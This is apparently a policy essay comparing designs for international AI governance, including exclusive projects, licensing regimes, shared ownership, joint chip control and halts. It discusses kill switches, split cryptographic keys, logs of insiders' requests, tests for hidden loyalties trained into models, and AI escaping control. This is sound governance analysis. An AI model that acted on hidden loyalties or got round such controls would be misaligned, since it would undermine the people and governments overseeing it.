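As a check on the project, selling the weights has the great advantage that the project can't undo the sale. A government that holds its own copy can keep running it after the project has cut off everyone else, and could use it to examine the project's newer models for hidden loyalties. But the sale is also dangerous because it can't be undone. A model only 17 months old might help with biological weapons, and thieves could steal it from any buyer's servers. Under an exclusive mandate, the drafter could limit the sale to a few governments with the required security and forbid them to train the model further.

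Hadshar and Davidson think that such measures could reduce the risk of a decisive strategic advantage to a very low level if governments implement them well, though the leader would still be hugely powerful. Their view seems optimistic for a period when AI systems do most AI research. If effective compute grew a hundredfold in a year during that period, a tenfold difference would be only six months of progress, but it might separate a system that works as well as a human expert from one that works far better.

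**Watching the insiders.** In Hastings-Woodhouse's proposal, the division that plans for stolen weights would also plan for an attempt by insiders to seize power. The leaders it reports to would be the people most able to make such an attempt, so the member states should hold this plan themselves. The plan should name who may order the power cut and who takes over the project. A simpler measure is to send every founder a continuous record of who uses the newest model and what they ask it to do. The executive in *AI Behind Closed Doors* gets far because nobody else can see his requests. With the record, other people would have a chance to notice while police and courts could still stop him.

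If a project decided to disobey, the only checks that would still work are the weights already in other hands and perhaps chips that need constant permission. The other checks have to be applied earlier, so a mandate should require the founders' consent before the project uses a new model in its own research, rather than when it wants to release the model to the public.

### When licensed projects drift apart

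Several licences would leave other capable projects in existence, and Hadshar and Davidson value this most. But two projects that start out equal need not stay equal. Suppose that one doubles its capability every four months and the other every five. After two years the ratio between them is

$$\frac{2^{24/4}}{2^{24/5}} = 2^{1.2} \approx 2.3.$$

After four years it is about 5.3. Equal compute caps would not prevent this if the faster project simply has better methods.

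One project's lead over another can also grow when both follow exactly the same path. In ordinary exponential growth, a project that is three months behind always has the same fraction of the leader's capability. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out that if growth is super-exponential, with each doubling taking less time than the last, a small initial lead becomes proportionally larger. Suppose, for illustration, that the leader's capability after $t$ months is $1/(24-t)$ and its rival's is $1/(27-t)$, which keeps the rival three months behind. The leader starts 12.5% ahead. It is 25% ahead after a year, and has twice the rival's capability after 21 months and four times after 23. The formula goes to infinity at month 24, so it fails near that point, but a real advantage could become decisive well before then.

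The licence can limit the capability gap between projects. If the authorizing body's evaluators find that one project has reached, say, 1.5 times the capability of the next, the leading project would have to pause or share its methods until the gap closes. This would happen after about 12 months in the example with different doubling times, and after 18 months in the accelerating example, with only a few months left to act. Capability has no agreed unit, so the projects would argue about the measurement. A pause is the better penalty, because a lagging project might deliberately do less research if it expects to get its rival's methods.

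A balance also fails if the licensees cooperate against everyone else. In the invented case, the American and Chinese projects have 80 of the 100 units of compute. They could agree not to sell their best systems abroad, divide other countries into spheres of influence, or block a fourth licence. Customers would then be no better off than under a monopoly. American antitrust law strongly discourages companies from doing this, but no court enforces such a law against two governments.

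Safety rules make this kind of collusion easier, because projects that report incidents to each other, pause together and meet the same evaluators also have regular opportunities to discuss prices and newcomers. The authorizing body could open those meetings to observers from states without their own project. It could also give those states a vote on new licences, since they lose the most from a cartel.

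Competition between states also does little to protect their citizens. A government could replace its soldiers, police and officials with AI systems loyal to its leader while staying within its compute cap and reporting every incident on time. The threat of sabotage deters governments from seeking dominance over their rivals, but it gives those rivals no reason to risk a war over what a leader does to his own citizens.

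The sample licence given earlier names one laboratory in China. If each of the three licences works that way, the regime creates three national monopolies, each with the same dangers at home that Hadshar and Davidson see in a single western project. A state could instead divide its allowance among several companies. If the United States split its 30 units under proportional caps among three companies with 10 each, none of them could easily dominate the country. But by the lead formula, the American front-runner would go from nearly four months ahead of the Chinese project, which has 18 units, to more than four months behind it.

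Washington is unlikely to accept that unless Beijing divides its allowance too, and dividing Beijing's among laboratories that all answer to the same party leadership would achieve little. A licence can do somewhat more through its evaluators. Under MacAskill's draft treaty, the principles that guide the AI should prevent loyalty to any single country or person, and a licence could include the same ban. Foreign evaluators would have the skill to test for such loyalties, and they would have less to fear from the project's government than its own citizens do. But they would see only the model that the laboratory submits, and a ministry could add a loyalty by training its own version afterwards. The licence therefore has to cover every later version that the army and the police use.

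## Winning the consent of states and companies left out

A treaty that closes laboratories, or sends foreign evaluators to test an army's models, needs the consent of governments that can refuse. The two designs leave different governments and companies worse off, so drafters have to work out what each would lose before deciding what to offer.

| Party | What it loses under an exclusive mandate | What it loses under licences |
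|---|---|---|
| United States | The leading projects, which it now has to share | Part of its lead, if caps are equal |
| China | Its own project, in exchange for a place in someone else's | Its hope of overtaking, if caps are proportional |
| Middle powers | Their plans for a joint project | Little if they hold a licence, otherwise the chance to build a frontier model |
| States without a project | Little | The chance to start one later |
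| AI companies | Their frontier business, unless they win the contract | Control of their own pace; newcomers may find no licence left |

The countries and companies now ahead in AI lose the most if one international project has an exclusive mandate. A licensing regime lets them continue, but it writes the current ranking of countries into law. If the treaty allows three licences and India wants a fourth in ten years, the three holders will have a strong reason to refuse.

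Either design would also hurt countries that rely on models with public weights, since a rule that protects weights from theft would stop developers from publishing the best ones. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Beijing is using open-source AI to court other countries. Governments that accept these models would want guaranteed access to licensed models before they agreed to a treaty that cut off the open ones.

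### What MacAskill would offer and threaten

Under MacAskill's Intelsat for AGI, a Forethought plan, a state that stopped frontier training without joining would get cheap but restricted access to the project's models and could trade in AI-related and AI-generated products. Members would promise not to use AI to violate its sovereignty, and it would receive part of the 10% of equity set aside for states in good standing. A state that continued training would lose all of this, and the countries that make advanced chips would refuse to supply it.

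Much of the plan is about persuading Washington. MacAskill wants a group of smaller democracies to form a coalition and then bargain with the United States together. They could offer to share the costs, send their best researchers and give the project priority for new chips. They could also threaten to withhold chips and lithography machines, sell them to China instead, stop their citizens from working on American projects, or build a project of their own. He admits that many of these threats seem unlikely today, but he thinks governments would behave very differently if they expected AGI soon and superintelligence shortly afterwards. He also thinks Washington would be giving up so little that the threats might not have to be very credible.

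MacAskill thinks that if American leaders expect AI to matter about as much as electricity did, the main attraction of an international project is sharing the cost. If they expect an intelligence explosion, they will accept much greater sacrifices, and threats from allies become more believable. He thinks an international project is more likely in the second case, but that leaders are more likely to hold the first view. That is a problem for his plan because it offers little cost-sharing. The eight other founders would together pay only 15% of the budget, while private investors now pay for most American frontier work.

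The plan to put half of the computing power abroad is another obstacle. On 20 November 2026, President Trump said he would not let American companies build data centres abroad, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). An American government with that policy would be unlikely to pay to build half of a project's data centres in other countries.

Companies would get some compensation. The project's unusually large training runs should make its contracts attractive, and the largest companies could buy equity. MacAskill also expects the project to buy so many chips that ASML and TSMC would not lose money by giving up other customers. A developer that neither won a contract nor could afford much equity would get nothing, and it would probably lobby against the treaty. The cheapest remedy is to hire several developers to share the work, which would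 also keep their staff from leaving for a country outside the agreement.

### Whether the package would move China

MacAskill would invite China to join but not as a founder, because he presumes the United States would not accept China in that role. China has about 17% of the world's people but would receive roughly 0.9% of the project as a state in good standing. In return, it would close frontier work that now uses about 14% of the world's AI computing power.

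China could also buy equity. But even if it bought all the equity for sale, which is nearly a quarter of the project, the nine founders would still have just enough votes to pass major decisions without it.

China has little reason to accept a treaty that closes its laboratories, because its best models are nearly as capable as American ones. VOV's *AI sẽ chốt ai thắng ai trong cạnh tranh chiến lược*, a Vietnamese analysis, cites Stanford's AI Index for 2026, which found that American and Chinese models had repeatedly swapped the lead since early 2025 and that the best American model was only about 2.7% ahead in March 2026. The United States still has a large advantage in data centres and computing power, so China might be more likely to welcome a treaty that limits equipment.

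The threat to cut off China's chips has lost force because Washington has already carried out much of it. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that the most advanced Nvidia chip China may buy, under licence, is the second-tier H200. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said China was ordering few of them while it built up its own chip industry, which he thought was probably many years behind. On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened the limits again, including on overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. China might be more interested in an offer to restore access, such as Belfield's proposal to sell advanced chips to states that accept safeguards.

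Exclusion from trade in AI-generated products could be a much bigger threat, since almost any manufactured good might count if factories everywhere come to use AI. But it would also hurt Japan, South Korea and Germany, three founders that trade heavily with China, and China could retaliate. Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* (2026) describes two ways it could do this. China restricts exports of rare earths, metals that American manufacturers need, and has suspended some of the restrictions only until January 2027, when a trade truce with the United States ends. The American government has also warned that companies that comply with American sanctions or export controls could have their assets in China confiscated under new Chinese regulations. Beijing says the regulations target no particular country.

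The promise to respect China's sovereignty is probably the most valuable part of the package, since fear of an American superintelligence would be China's main reason to keep its own project going. But the United States would hold a majority in the organization making the promise, and the promise might be unenforceable once superintelligence exists. Beijing would want a physical guarantee, such as a share of the chips or a way to shut them down.

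Making China a tenth founder under MacAskill's plan would take little voting power from the other nine. Major decisions need a two-thirds majority, which would be seven of ten founders, so the other nine could still approve one without Beijing. China would also hold one piece of a split key, which reveals nothing on its own. The larger concession would be the kill switch, which the leadership of every founder could reach.

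Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, suggests a variant in which several countries each hold a cryptographic key and regularly send a signed message to the data centres, which keep running as long as enough messages arrive. If ten founders held keys and the centres needed four messages, seven founders would have to withhold theirs to stop the work. Washington could accept this far more easily than a switch in Beijing, but it would not reassure Beijing, which would need six of America's partners to withhold their messages too.

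China would almost certainly refuse these terms. The package would mostly attract states that were not going to build a frontier model anyway, and their consent would mainly leave fewer places to hide a project.

### A project run by the United Nations

MacAskill thinks a project led by the United Nations would be more legitimate than his coalition and more likely to include China, which would reduce the risk of a race or a war. He still prefers the coalition because it is more feasible, makes fewer concessions to authoritarian governments and is less vulnerable to stalemate in the Security Council, where the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France each have a veto.

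If the Security Council had to approve the start of a training run, any permanent member could block it, which would slow the project and perhaps make it safer. But if the Council had to approve a pause, any permanent member could keep the run going. A UN mandate would therefore have to make permission expire unless the Council renews it, so that a deadlock stops the training.

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), Bostrom doubts that an international project would ever start. He argues that the people who now hold power and money would have little incentive to support it. International organizations are often slow, and as far as anyone knew in 2025, neither they nor any government ran a frontier project. A staff drawn from nearly 200 countries would also be very hard to protect against spies. He points out that a UN advisory body's 2024 report recommended only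 a scientific panel, help for poorer countries and better coordination.

China's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 supported discussions within the UN framework on setting up an international institution to govern AI. The initiative concerns rules and does not commit China to closing any project.

The legitimacy of a UN project would help most with China, where MacAskill's plan is weakest. But universal membership would add about 190 negotiators, and only a handful of states could build a rival project or sabotage the authorized one. A UN body seems better suited to issuing licences than to training models. The states that matter most could negotiate the terms, and the General Assembly could endorse those terms and choose observers, which would give other states a say without giving them access to the model weights.

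### Bostrom's case for spreading ownership instead

Bostrom's proposal, "open global investment", leaves development with one or more companies and lets people and governments everywhere buy shares in them. Governments would still regulate the companies, but the host, probably the United States, would promise not to nationalize them, impose punitive taxes or force foreign shareholders to sell. A company could place some data centres abroad to make seizure harder.

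He expects investors to defend the arrangement out of self-interest. If politicians and wealthy families in many countries own part of the leading developer, they will resist attempts to seize it, and a rival state that shares in the profits has a little less reason to race or attack. The arrangement also relies on company law and property rights, which already exist, whereas a treaty organization would have to build its own rules and reputation.

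Bostrom uses it to answer each of the better-known models:

- An American Manhattan Project would exclude 95.8% of the world's population from ownership and need enormous public funding.
- A "CERN for AGI" would share more widely, but it would also need public money, might be slow to set up, and would have to keep secrets with staff from all over the world.
- An Intelsat for AGI comes closer, because its members invest for a return, but it leaves out the private owners who might protect it from its host government.

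He adds that neither CERN nor Intelsat prevents rival projects by itself, and that his own model does not either. MacAskill's version differs less from Intelsat, since it would also sell equity to companies and individuals.

Bostrom answers the objection that shares go to the rich by comparing Gini coefficients, which measure inequality from 0 (everyone has the same) to 1 (one person has everything). He estimates a coefficient of 0.90 to 0.92 for worldwide stock ownership. The figure would be 0.96 for a national project in which all Americans had equal stakes and nobody else had any. Ownership of stocks is therefore spread slightly more evenly across the world than ownership of such a project would be. The comparison covers ownership at the start and is less informative about control, because a handful of asset managers cast many of the votes.

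A rival government that bought shares could also end up with a large part of the profit but little control. In Bostrom's illustration, Class A shares carry one vote, Class B shares 10 and Class C shares 1,000. Class A shares are for everyone, while the other classes might be for founders or for citizens of countries that accept rules for responsible AI. Suppose the company issues 900 million A shares, 90 million B shares and 10 million C shares, and every share receives the same profit. A country that buys 200 million A shares gets 20% of the profit, the highest stake Bostrom suggests for one country, but only 1.7% of the votes. Holders of the C shares get 1% of the profit and 85% of the votes. Bostrom says that votes should ideally be widely spread as well, and a treaty that relied on his model would have to set the ratio of votes between share classes.

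Foreign shareholders could also lose their stake if relations with the host country broke down. Western governments froze Russia's central bank reserves in 2022, so Beijing knows that a rival could do the same to its assets in a crisis. Bostrom describes how the US limits foreign ownership and voting in its defence contractors, and an AGI company would probably become one. He concedes that shares would not now persuade America's rivals to give up their own projects, though they might make those projects less urgent, and could be enough to persuade them if everyone came to see racing as extremely dangerous.

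The proposal fits either design. The United States could license one company and press other countries to ban the rest, or several companies could compete, and Bostrom does not favor either. He accepts that China might close its laboratories for a joint intergovernmental project but not for an American company. He replies that both governments are far from closing any laboratories, and that whatever changed their minds might also make the company acceptable. That seems too hopeful, because a Chinese leader could present a joint project at home as a partnership between equals, but would find that much harder with a minority stake in a company under American law.

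For companies, though, this is the most attractive proposal, because they keep their business and gain access to more capital. Part of the proposal is already happening. Bostrom listed Anthropic among the private developers in 2025, and in November 2026 the company sold shares to the public.

### A further project by the middle powers

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative argues on behalf of countries that neither design would put first. Its November 2025 blueprint, whose 29 signatories include the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls them "bridge powers", meaning states with good researchers and some computing power but not enough to stay at the frontier alone. Without a frontier model, they must either adopt American or Chinese systems, whose suppliers can read their data, raise prices or cut them off, or do without and fall behind in industry and defence.

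A licence for each of the two leaders would make that choice permanent, so the blueprint matters to a drafter. It compares four options: buying access to closed models, using models with public weights, backing a national company, and building a model together. It rates only the joint project favourably on all three of competitiveness, sovereignty and cost, which may reflect the blueprint's support for such a project.

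Computing power is the main difficulty. The blueprint puts the United States at the equivalent of 1,079,000 H100 chips in October 2025, China at 231,000 and the other G7 countries together at 79,000. If each side put all its chips into one project, those G7 countries would be about 19 months behind the United States under the lead formula used earlier. The European Union plans five "gigafactories" with at least 100,000 advanced chips each by 2027. On the assumptions used earlier for a secret training run, one gigafactory could do $10^{27}$ FLOP in about 290 days, so the partnership could reach MacAskill's threshold and would need a licence. The United States would still lead, because American companies are also adding computing power.

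The signatories think the project could make up for some of this with better methods, as DeepSeek in China and Mistral in France did when they came close to the frontier for less money. They also count on talent, since 87 of the 100 most cited researchers in machine learning come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. That figure counts potential recruits, including people who left home years ago for American companies.

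The cost may be much higher than the blueprint suggests. Its signatories project that the leading training run will cost \$6.6 billion in 2028 and that this cost will grow 2.4-fold a year, to about \$38 billion in 2030, compared with MacAskill's \$1 trillion. They warn that the data behind their projection are unreliable. A group of rich countries could pay \$38 billion without much trouble, but not \$1 trillion.

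The partnership would also depend on American chips for years, so Washington could stop it or set conditions. Even so, Trump's remarks on foreign data centres strengthen the argument for building it. If American companies stop building data centres in Europe, governments there will have to build their own computing power or rent it from across the Atlantic.

The blueprint does not ban other projects, and its own project could hold the third licence in a licensing regime. A working project would also give its members bargaining power, since anyone who wanted it closed could offer them votes in return. But it would add a competitor, which usually raises the risk of disaster in the race model. The signatories hope, however, that a responsible project would attract scarce researchers and so push the others to behave better. That might work on companies that compete for the same people, but less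 well on a Chinese state project.

### Where the governments stood in late 2026

In June, Bessent called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). Later talks have been about managing that competition. At the White House on 24 September, President Xi Jinping urged safeguards to keep AI under human control, while Trump resisted curbs (The Business Times, 2026, *'Under human control'*). They still agreed on an incident channel and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", whose next exchange was due by November (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). The name is broader than it sounds, because VOV reports that a September executive order told federal agencies to use "superintelligence" for AI in general in their non-legal communications.

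Bessent set out the American aims in a speech in New York on 10 November. He expected the two governments to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command, and to warn each other directly of serious incidents. He also said they should "harbor no illusions" about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

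The Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit met in Shenzhen on 18 and 19 November. China had proposed a statement supporting wider use of AI for human well-being that would also address unsafe development and the digital divide, according to Elbalad's *أبيك" يشدد على الاستخدام الآمن والموثوق للذكاء الاصطناعي لدعم النمو الشامل* (2026). The leaders adopted a text titled *APEC Statement on Harnessing Digital and Emerging Technologies for Employment and Prosperity* (People's Daily, 2026). Their main declaration encourages members to deal with data breaches, online scams and deliberate misuse of new technologies, according to TASS's *APEC to combat online fraud and AI-enabled crime*. Trump told the summit that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence.

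Trump and Xi met on the last day. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions that use AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this. The Chinese news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported that Xi called for joint work to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. On 20 November Trump went further and announced "joint guardrails" with Xi, a change from his earlier insistence that regulation would help China win. KJZZ reports that he did not say what they would contain, when the two governments would negotiate them or how they would apply. The leaders were due to meet again in Miami on 14 and 15 December.

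None of these statements proposes a joint frontier project or an international licence. An agreement on human control of weapons concerns how armies use AI, and governments would use an incident channel after something has gone wrong. Trump's guardrails could in principle become licence conditions, but he would first have to accept foreign inspectors, which is hard to reconcile with what he told the APEC summit a day or two earlier. Bessent's exchange of testing methods is the most useful to a drafter, because common evaluators can start work only when both governments accept the same tests.

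## Combining the two designs or moving from one to the other

Since no government has committed to either design, drafters can still mix them. One project could do the largest training runs while companies do the rest, a joint project could operate alongside licensed ones, or states could keep their own projects and share control of the chips. States could also adopt the designs one after the other under a treaty, for example by starting with a halt.

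### One project trains and many companies sell

One comment on Hadshar and Davidson's Forethought paper proposes a "Pre-Training Project" that alone would pretrain frontier models for the western bloc. Its work would be limited to pretraining, checking each model for catastrophic risks, and any further training those two jobs require, such as training the model to do AI research. At least six companies would adapt the models, build products, sell access and test the safety of particular uses.

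Only one organization could then increase the effective compute used for pretraining, so Western companies would stop racing each other to build bigger models, though the bloc could still race China. Customers could choose among several sellers, as they could under licences. The project could not decide who benefits from the technology or spend monopoly profits on lobbying. According to the comment, it is not yet known whether these limits would hold.

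Banning the project from selling to the public wouldn't prevent monopoly prices, because the companies that sell to the public would have only one supplier. The project could raise its charges until it collected most of their profit, and customers would pay nearly as much as if they bought from it directly. The authorizing body would therefore have to set the price and require the project to offer every company the same terms.

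The project would also have to decide where the companies adapt the model. If six companies each received the weights, and each had an independent 10% chance (a made-up figure) of having them stolen, the chance of at least one theft would be 47%. If the companies worked on the project's servers instead, the project could watch their methods and cut off their access. A separate hosting organization, barred from training or selling models, would reduce both the risk of theft and the project's power over the companies, but it would be another institution to supervise.

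The harder problem is that a company can add a lot to a model after pretraining by training it further, connecting it to tools, letting it reason for longer, or running many copies on one task. By one estimate, such improvements roughly triple what a fixed amount of hardware can do each year. If the project released one model a year, by the end of the year the companies' versions would perform like a model with three times the training compute, which is about eight months of progress by the lead formula used earlier. The project's safety check would have covered a much weaker system than the one on sale, and the companies would be racing again over later training.

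A treaty could limit each company's added training to a tenth of the computation used for pretraining. For a pretraining run of $10^{27}$ FLOP, the limit would be $10^{26}$, which takes 16,000 chips 180 days under the earlier assumptions. Inspectors would have to measure these runs, so the design would lose much of the simplicity that makes a monopoly easier to check. The treaty's limit on training also wouldn't restrict the computation used to run the finished models. Independent evaluators would have to test the finished products with the best tools available, and the companies would need licences. This design would combine an exclusive mandate for pretraining with a licensing regime for everything after it.

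Even if all these limits held, an intelligence recursion could happen entirely inside the project, so member states would need a say before each new model helps build its successor.

### An allied project beside regulated companies

Belfield would begin with regulated companies and add a joint project led by the United States, with its allies and leading western companies as partners. The closest precedent he cites is the F-35 fighter programme. The United States led it, and allies paid for different levels of access and shares of the contracts. Its initial research and development cost about \$400 billion, and it became notorious for delays and overruns.

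The partners would first commit to buying the next generation of AI chips. They would use the chips to build a pilot cluster and train one frontier model under strict tests, then decide every year or two whether to pay for a larger one. The project could send the weights to licensed companies or agencies in member countries, which would adapt the model and sell access. Belfield compares this to a central plant that enriches uranium for many power stations. His proposed International AI Agency would check that licensees did not copy the model or train dangerous abilities into it.

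If the pilot went well, the project would absorb the remaining private and national projects. Belfield would still allow private training, but chip makers would sell their best products to the project first, and perhaps eventually only to the project, while companies bought the previous generation. He ranks this allied project against its two alternatives on seven properties, with 1 as the best.

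| Property | Companies | National project | Allied project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Secure against theft | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Safe | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Avoids a race | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Peaceful | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Hard to misuse | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Feasible | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The ranks are Belfield's judgments, and he says he wants to contribute to the debate, not settle it. The allied project ranks first on five properties and last on feasibility. Feasibility deserves more than a seventh of the weight, because an infeasible project has none of the other virtues. Belfield also compares only western options. He thinks a joint project with China is neither feasible nor desirable because of the risk of espionage, so "peaceful" means that the allied project would alarm Beijing less than an American one would.

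He gives it that rank because an American president would find it hard to plan a surprise attack in secret if allies and companies had to agree. The project could also show China records it produces, such as a shortened risk assessment before each run. But he expects the US government to make the decisions, while allies are informed or consulted and can leave if they disagree. That is a weaker check than the votes in MacAskill's plan. Belfield thinks allies could use their chip factories, talent and electricity to threaten to build their own project, although he doubts that Japan or South Korea would risk losing American protection.

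The design is most vulnerable during the transition. In the invented case, the American and joint projects together have 70 units of compute and China has 30. If the pilot starts with 10 of the 70 and four companies have 15 each, China is about five months ahead of every western developer. When the pilot has grown to 35 units, the bloc leads by about one month, and its lead reaches the full 6.3 months only when the merger is complete. With the real shares, the companies would start slightly ahead of China, so the danger is smaller. But in either case, the companies would have to help a project that was going to replace them, and would probably keep their best staff.

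Selling all the best chips to one buyer would also create an exclusive mandate without a vote. A treaty that allowed an allied project alongside licensed companies should therefore require its members to vote before any such sale.

### Joint control of the computers

States could instead keep their own projects and share control over the computing hardware. Belfield describes chips that start a frontier training run only after every party has approved it with a cryptographic signature. Washington and Beijing could then each run a project and veto the other's runs. If the chips resisted tampering, this would prevent secret runs on registered chips and make a joint halt easy. However, a government could also withhold its signature during a trade dispute, and the two governments would probably end up trading approvals, each tolerating the other's risky runs to protect its own.

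The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy, a 2026 proposal that extends MAIM, goes further. An International Organization Controlling Compute Resources would gather most frontier computing power, for both training and use, in a few guarded sites, starting with existing large training centres. Nobody could do AI research above a compute threshold anywhere else. National teams could at first stay where they are, but they would no longer be separate projects by the test suggested earlier, because the organization could refuse their runs. As it merged the sites and lowered the threshold, the arrangement would in effect become an exclusive mandate.

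The plan gives states more independent power than MAGIC or Intelsat for AGI would. A minority of members, perhaps 30%, could switch off the computers remotely, so that no majority could shield a dangerous project. As a last resort, a single state could attack the sites, which the organization would place far from cities. Once conditions were stable, states would get back a growing share of the chips to run the organization's models, under quotas that might reflect population and need.

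The effect of the 30% rule depends heavily on how votes are allocated. If the members are the United States, China and eight middle powers, with one vote each, any three middle powers can shut down American computers. If votes instead follow hypothetical compute shares of 50% for the United States, 30% for China and 20% for the middle powers, either the United States or China can order a shutdown alone, but the middle powers can't even if they all vote together. Since the organization would also control computing for ordinary use, a shutdown could disrupt hospitals and banks uninvolved in the dispute. Separate switches for training and for use would make a shutdown less disruptive, and therefore make the threat of one more believable.

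Moving to this arrangement is riskier than the arrangement itself. France, Britain and the European Union would start a coalition and announce in advance, in deliberately vague terms, when they might intervene against projects outside it, with measures as severe as missile strikes. The proposal's author is unsure whether this would do more good than harm. The United States might respond by cooperating, or it might move its data centres underground and stop sharing information with its allies.

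### A joint project as the way out of a halt

The authorizing states could also begin by allowing no frontier projects. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, asks when states should relax such a limit. He assumes a cap on training compute, signed by China and the members of NATO, with the United States about seven months ahead of China. States would raise the cap in stages as they met agreed conditions. He surveyed eight treaties, on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, missile defence, climate and the ozone layer, and found that none defines a success that would end the treaty. They mostly set rules for how a dissatisfied member may leave.

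Finke judges possible conditions by four criteria. In order of priority, they are accuracy, sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. Accuracy means that a condition tracks the real risk, even when companies work hard to satisfy it on paper. Sovereignty means that a state keeps a plausible way out. Verifiability means that everyone can tell when the states have met the condition, and precedent means that earlier treaties have used something similar with success. This ranking assumes that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s. The rows below follow the same order.

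| Condition for relaxing the cap | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress in safety research and society's defences | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| None, so the cap stays | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| A global AI project exists | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| A state withdraws after extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
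| A fixed period has passed | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Conditions that a later body writes | Not rated | High | Not rated | Medium |

The global project ranks fourth of the six conditions that Finke rates on every criterion. It scores no better than a period without incidents on any criterion, and worse on sovereignty. Finke reasons that founding a project reduces the risk only indirectly, by letting its members spend more on safety without a competitor overtaking them. The project would still have to work out when development is safe. It might also become powerful compared with any one member, so he doubts that governments would want it. If the treaty required a particular state to join, that state could keep the cap in place for everyone by staying out.

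These are good reasons not to make the project the only condition, and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* doesn't. According to Finke, it would also require consensus that methods of aligning superintelligence work, and strong controls on misuse and proliferation. The restrictions on everyone else would presumably continue after the project started, so the halt would lead to an exclusive mandate.

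Finke recommends a five-year halt, during which a new organization drafts the conditions for relaxing it. If the parties can't agree on the conditions by then, they may extend the halt by two years or end it. A state that wants to resume development could simply reject every draft and then refuse the extension. Finke suggests letting a named group of signatories decide if unanimity looks unlikely. It would be safer still for the halt to continue unless that group votes to lift it.

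Any signatory could also leave on four months' notice after extraordinary events. Finke chose four months because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long, so signatories could respond if an outsider began to catch up. If every state capable of frontier development had signed, he would drop the right to withdraw.

Another drawback of a fixed end date is that developers who expect the halt to lapse can use it to prepare. If the world's stock of AI chips doubled every year, it would be 32 times larger after five years. By the lead formula, lifting the cap all at once would then release more than two years of normal growth. That is a strong reason to adopt Finke's gradual increases and to limit chip purchases during a halt.

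### Which step should come first

A halt would be the hardest starting point to negotiate, because the United States would have to freeze a lead that it now expects to extend. But it would give states time to build inspections before anyone trains a more dangerous system. ControlAI's *A Narrow Path* proposes twenty years for this, four times as long as Finke's period. Better algorithms keep reducing the computing power needed to train a dangerous system, so a halt that long would depend on restricting research as well as chips.

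Licences would be easier to negotiate than a single international project, since each leading state would keep its own project. A similar plan, reported in Axios' *First look* (2026), calls for an agreement among the major powers and a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China, under which several companies in several countries would approach superintelligence over many years, perhaps a decade. Evaluators and inspectors would gain experience working with rival governments while the systems were still relatively weak. The treaty could then require the licensed projects to merge when one of them reaches an agreed threshold, such as building a model that can do AI research on its own.

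This sequence could fail at the merger. In the invented case without caps, the American project would be almost four months ahead when the trigger came, and merging would let China catch up. Washington would have a strong reason to argue that the model had not quite reached the trigger, and after a few more months of delay the American lead might be large enough to make the treaty irrelevant. Pooling would also double the leading team's compute, from 50 units to 100, just as AI began to speed up its own development.

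Several clauses would help:

- The authorizing body's evaluators, not the licence holder, decide whether a model has reached the trigger.
- All licences then lapse automatically, so that a deadlock stops training.
- The merged project may use no more compute than the largest licensed project had, until its members vote otherwise.
- The members agree on the site, the votes and the senior staff when they sign, and run a small joint project from the start.

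Chips that need other members' signatures would help enforce the second clause. Without such chips, a government that ignored the lapse would face the same sanctions and threats as any other violator, and might by then care less about them.

Starting with one project and allowing others later avoids a merger at the worst moment. But the members would have to persuade the strongest organization in the world, and the government that hosts it, to accept competitors. Intelsat gave up its monopoly after Europe had acquired its own rockets and the US government wanted competition. An AI project might not face comparable pressure. Years of prohibition would also break up the outside teams that could have competed, so to make competition possible the members would have to share staff and methods, or even the model weights, which they couldn't take back if the decision proved wrong.

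Merging several projects into one is easier than splitting one into several, at least while the projects are close in strength. States that are unsure which design they want therefore have a reason to begin with licences or a halt, as long as the licences include a working way to stop all the projects. That reason is much weaker if they expect the race to become dangerous before a merger could take place, because they may never get the chance to merge.

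### The case for authorizing nobody

Miotti's 2023 draft treaty made no exception for MAGIC, and one reader thought this was right. The reader argued that a compute cap makes sense because nobody knows how to build AGI safely, and an AI that escapes control is just as dangerous if it escapes from an international laboratory. If the cap is low enough that crossing it is known to be safe, countries will want to cross it for their own projects. If it is high enough that nobody can be sure, crossing it isn't safe for MAGIC either. The reader also thought that people can accept a rule without exceptions, but not one that lets a "more responsible group" build the dangerous technology.

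The argument is strongest if safety depends on a discovery that nobody has made. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* gives reasons to think it does. Developers can sometimes find and activate features inside a model that are associated with certain outputs, but they can't say with certainty why it made a choice or how it will act in unfamiliar situations, and they can't set its goals by adjusting its weights. Better security wouldn't solve these problems.

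The argument is weaker if the danger also depends on how developers work. A project that trains slightly larger models, studies each one for a year and stops when it finds deception runs less risk than a company with a rival three months behind. Crossing the same threshold could be too dangerous for the company but acceptable for the project. The reader's point about what people will accept also has a counterexample, since most states have accepted a nuclear treaty that lets five countries keep their weapons. The disagreement is mostly about whether time and care are enough to make the next system safe, and the project's developers could find out only by building something.

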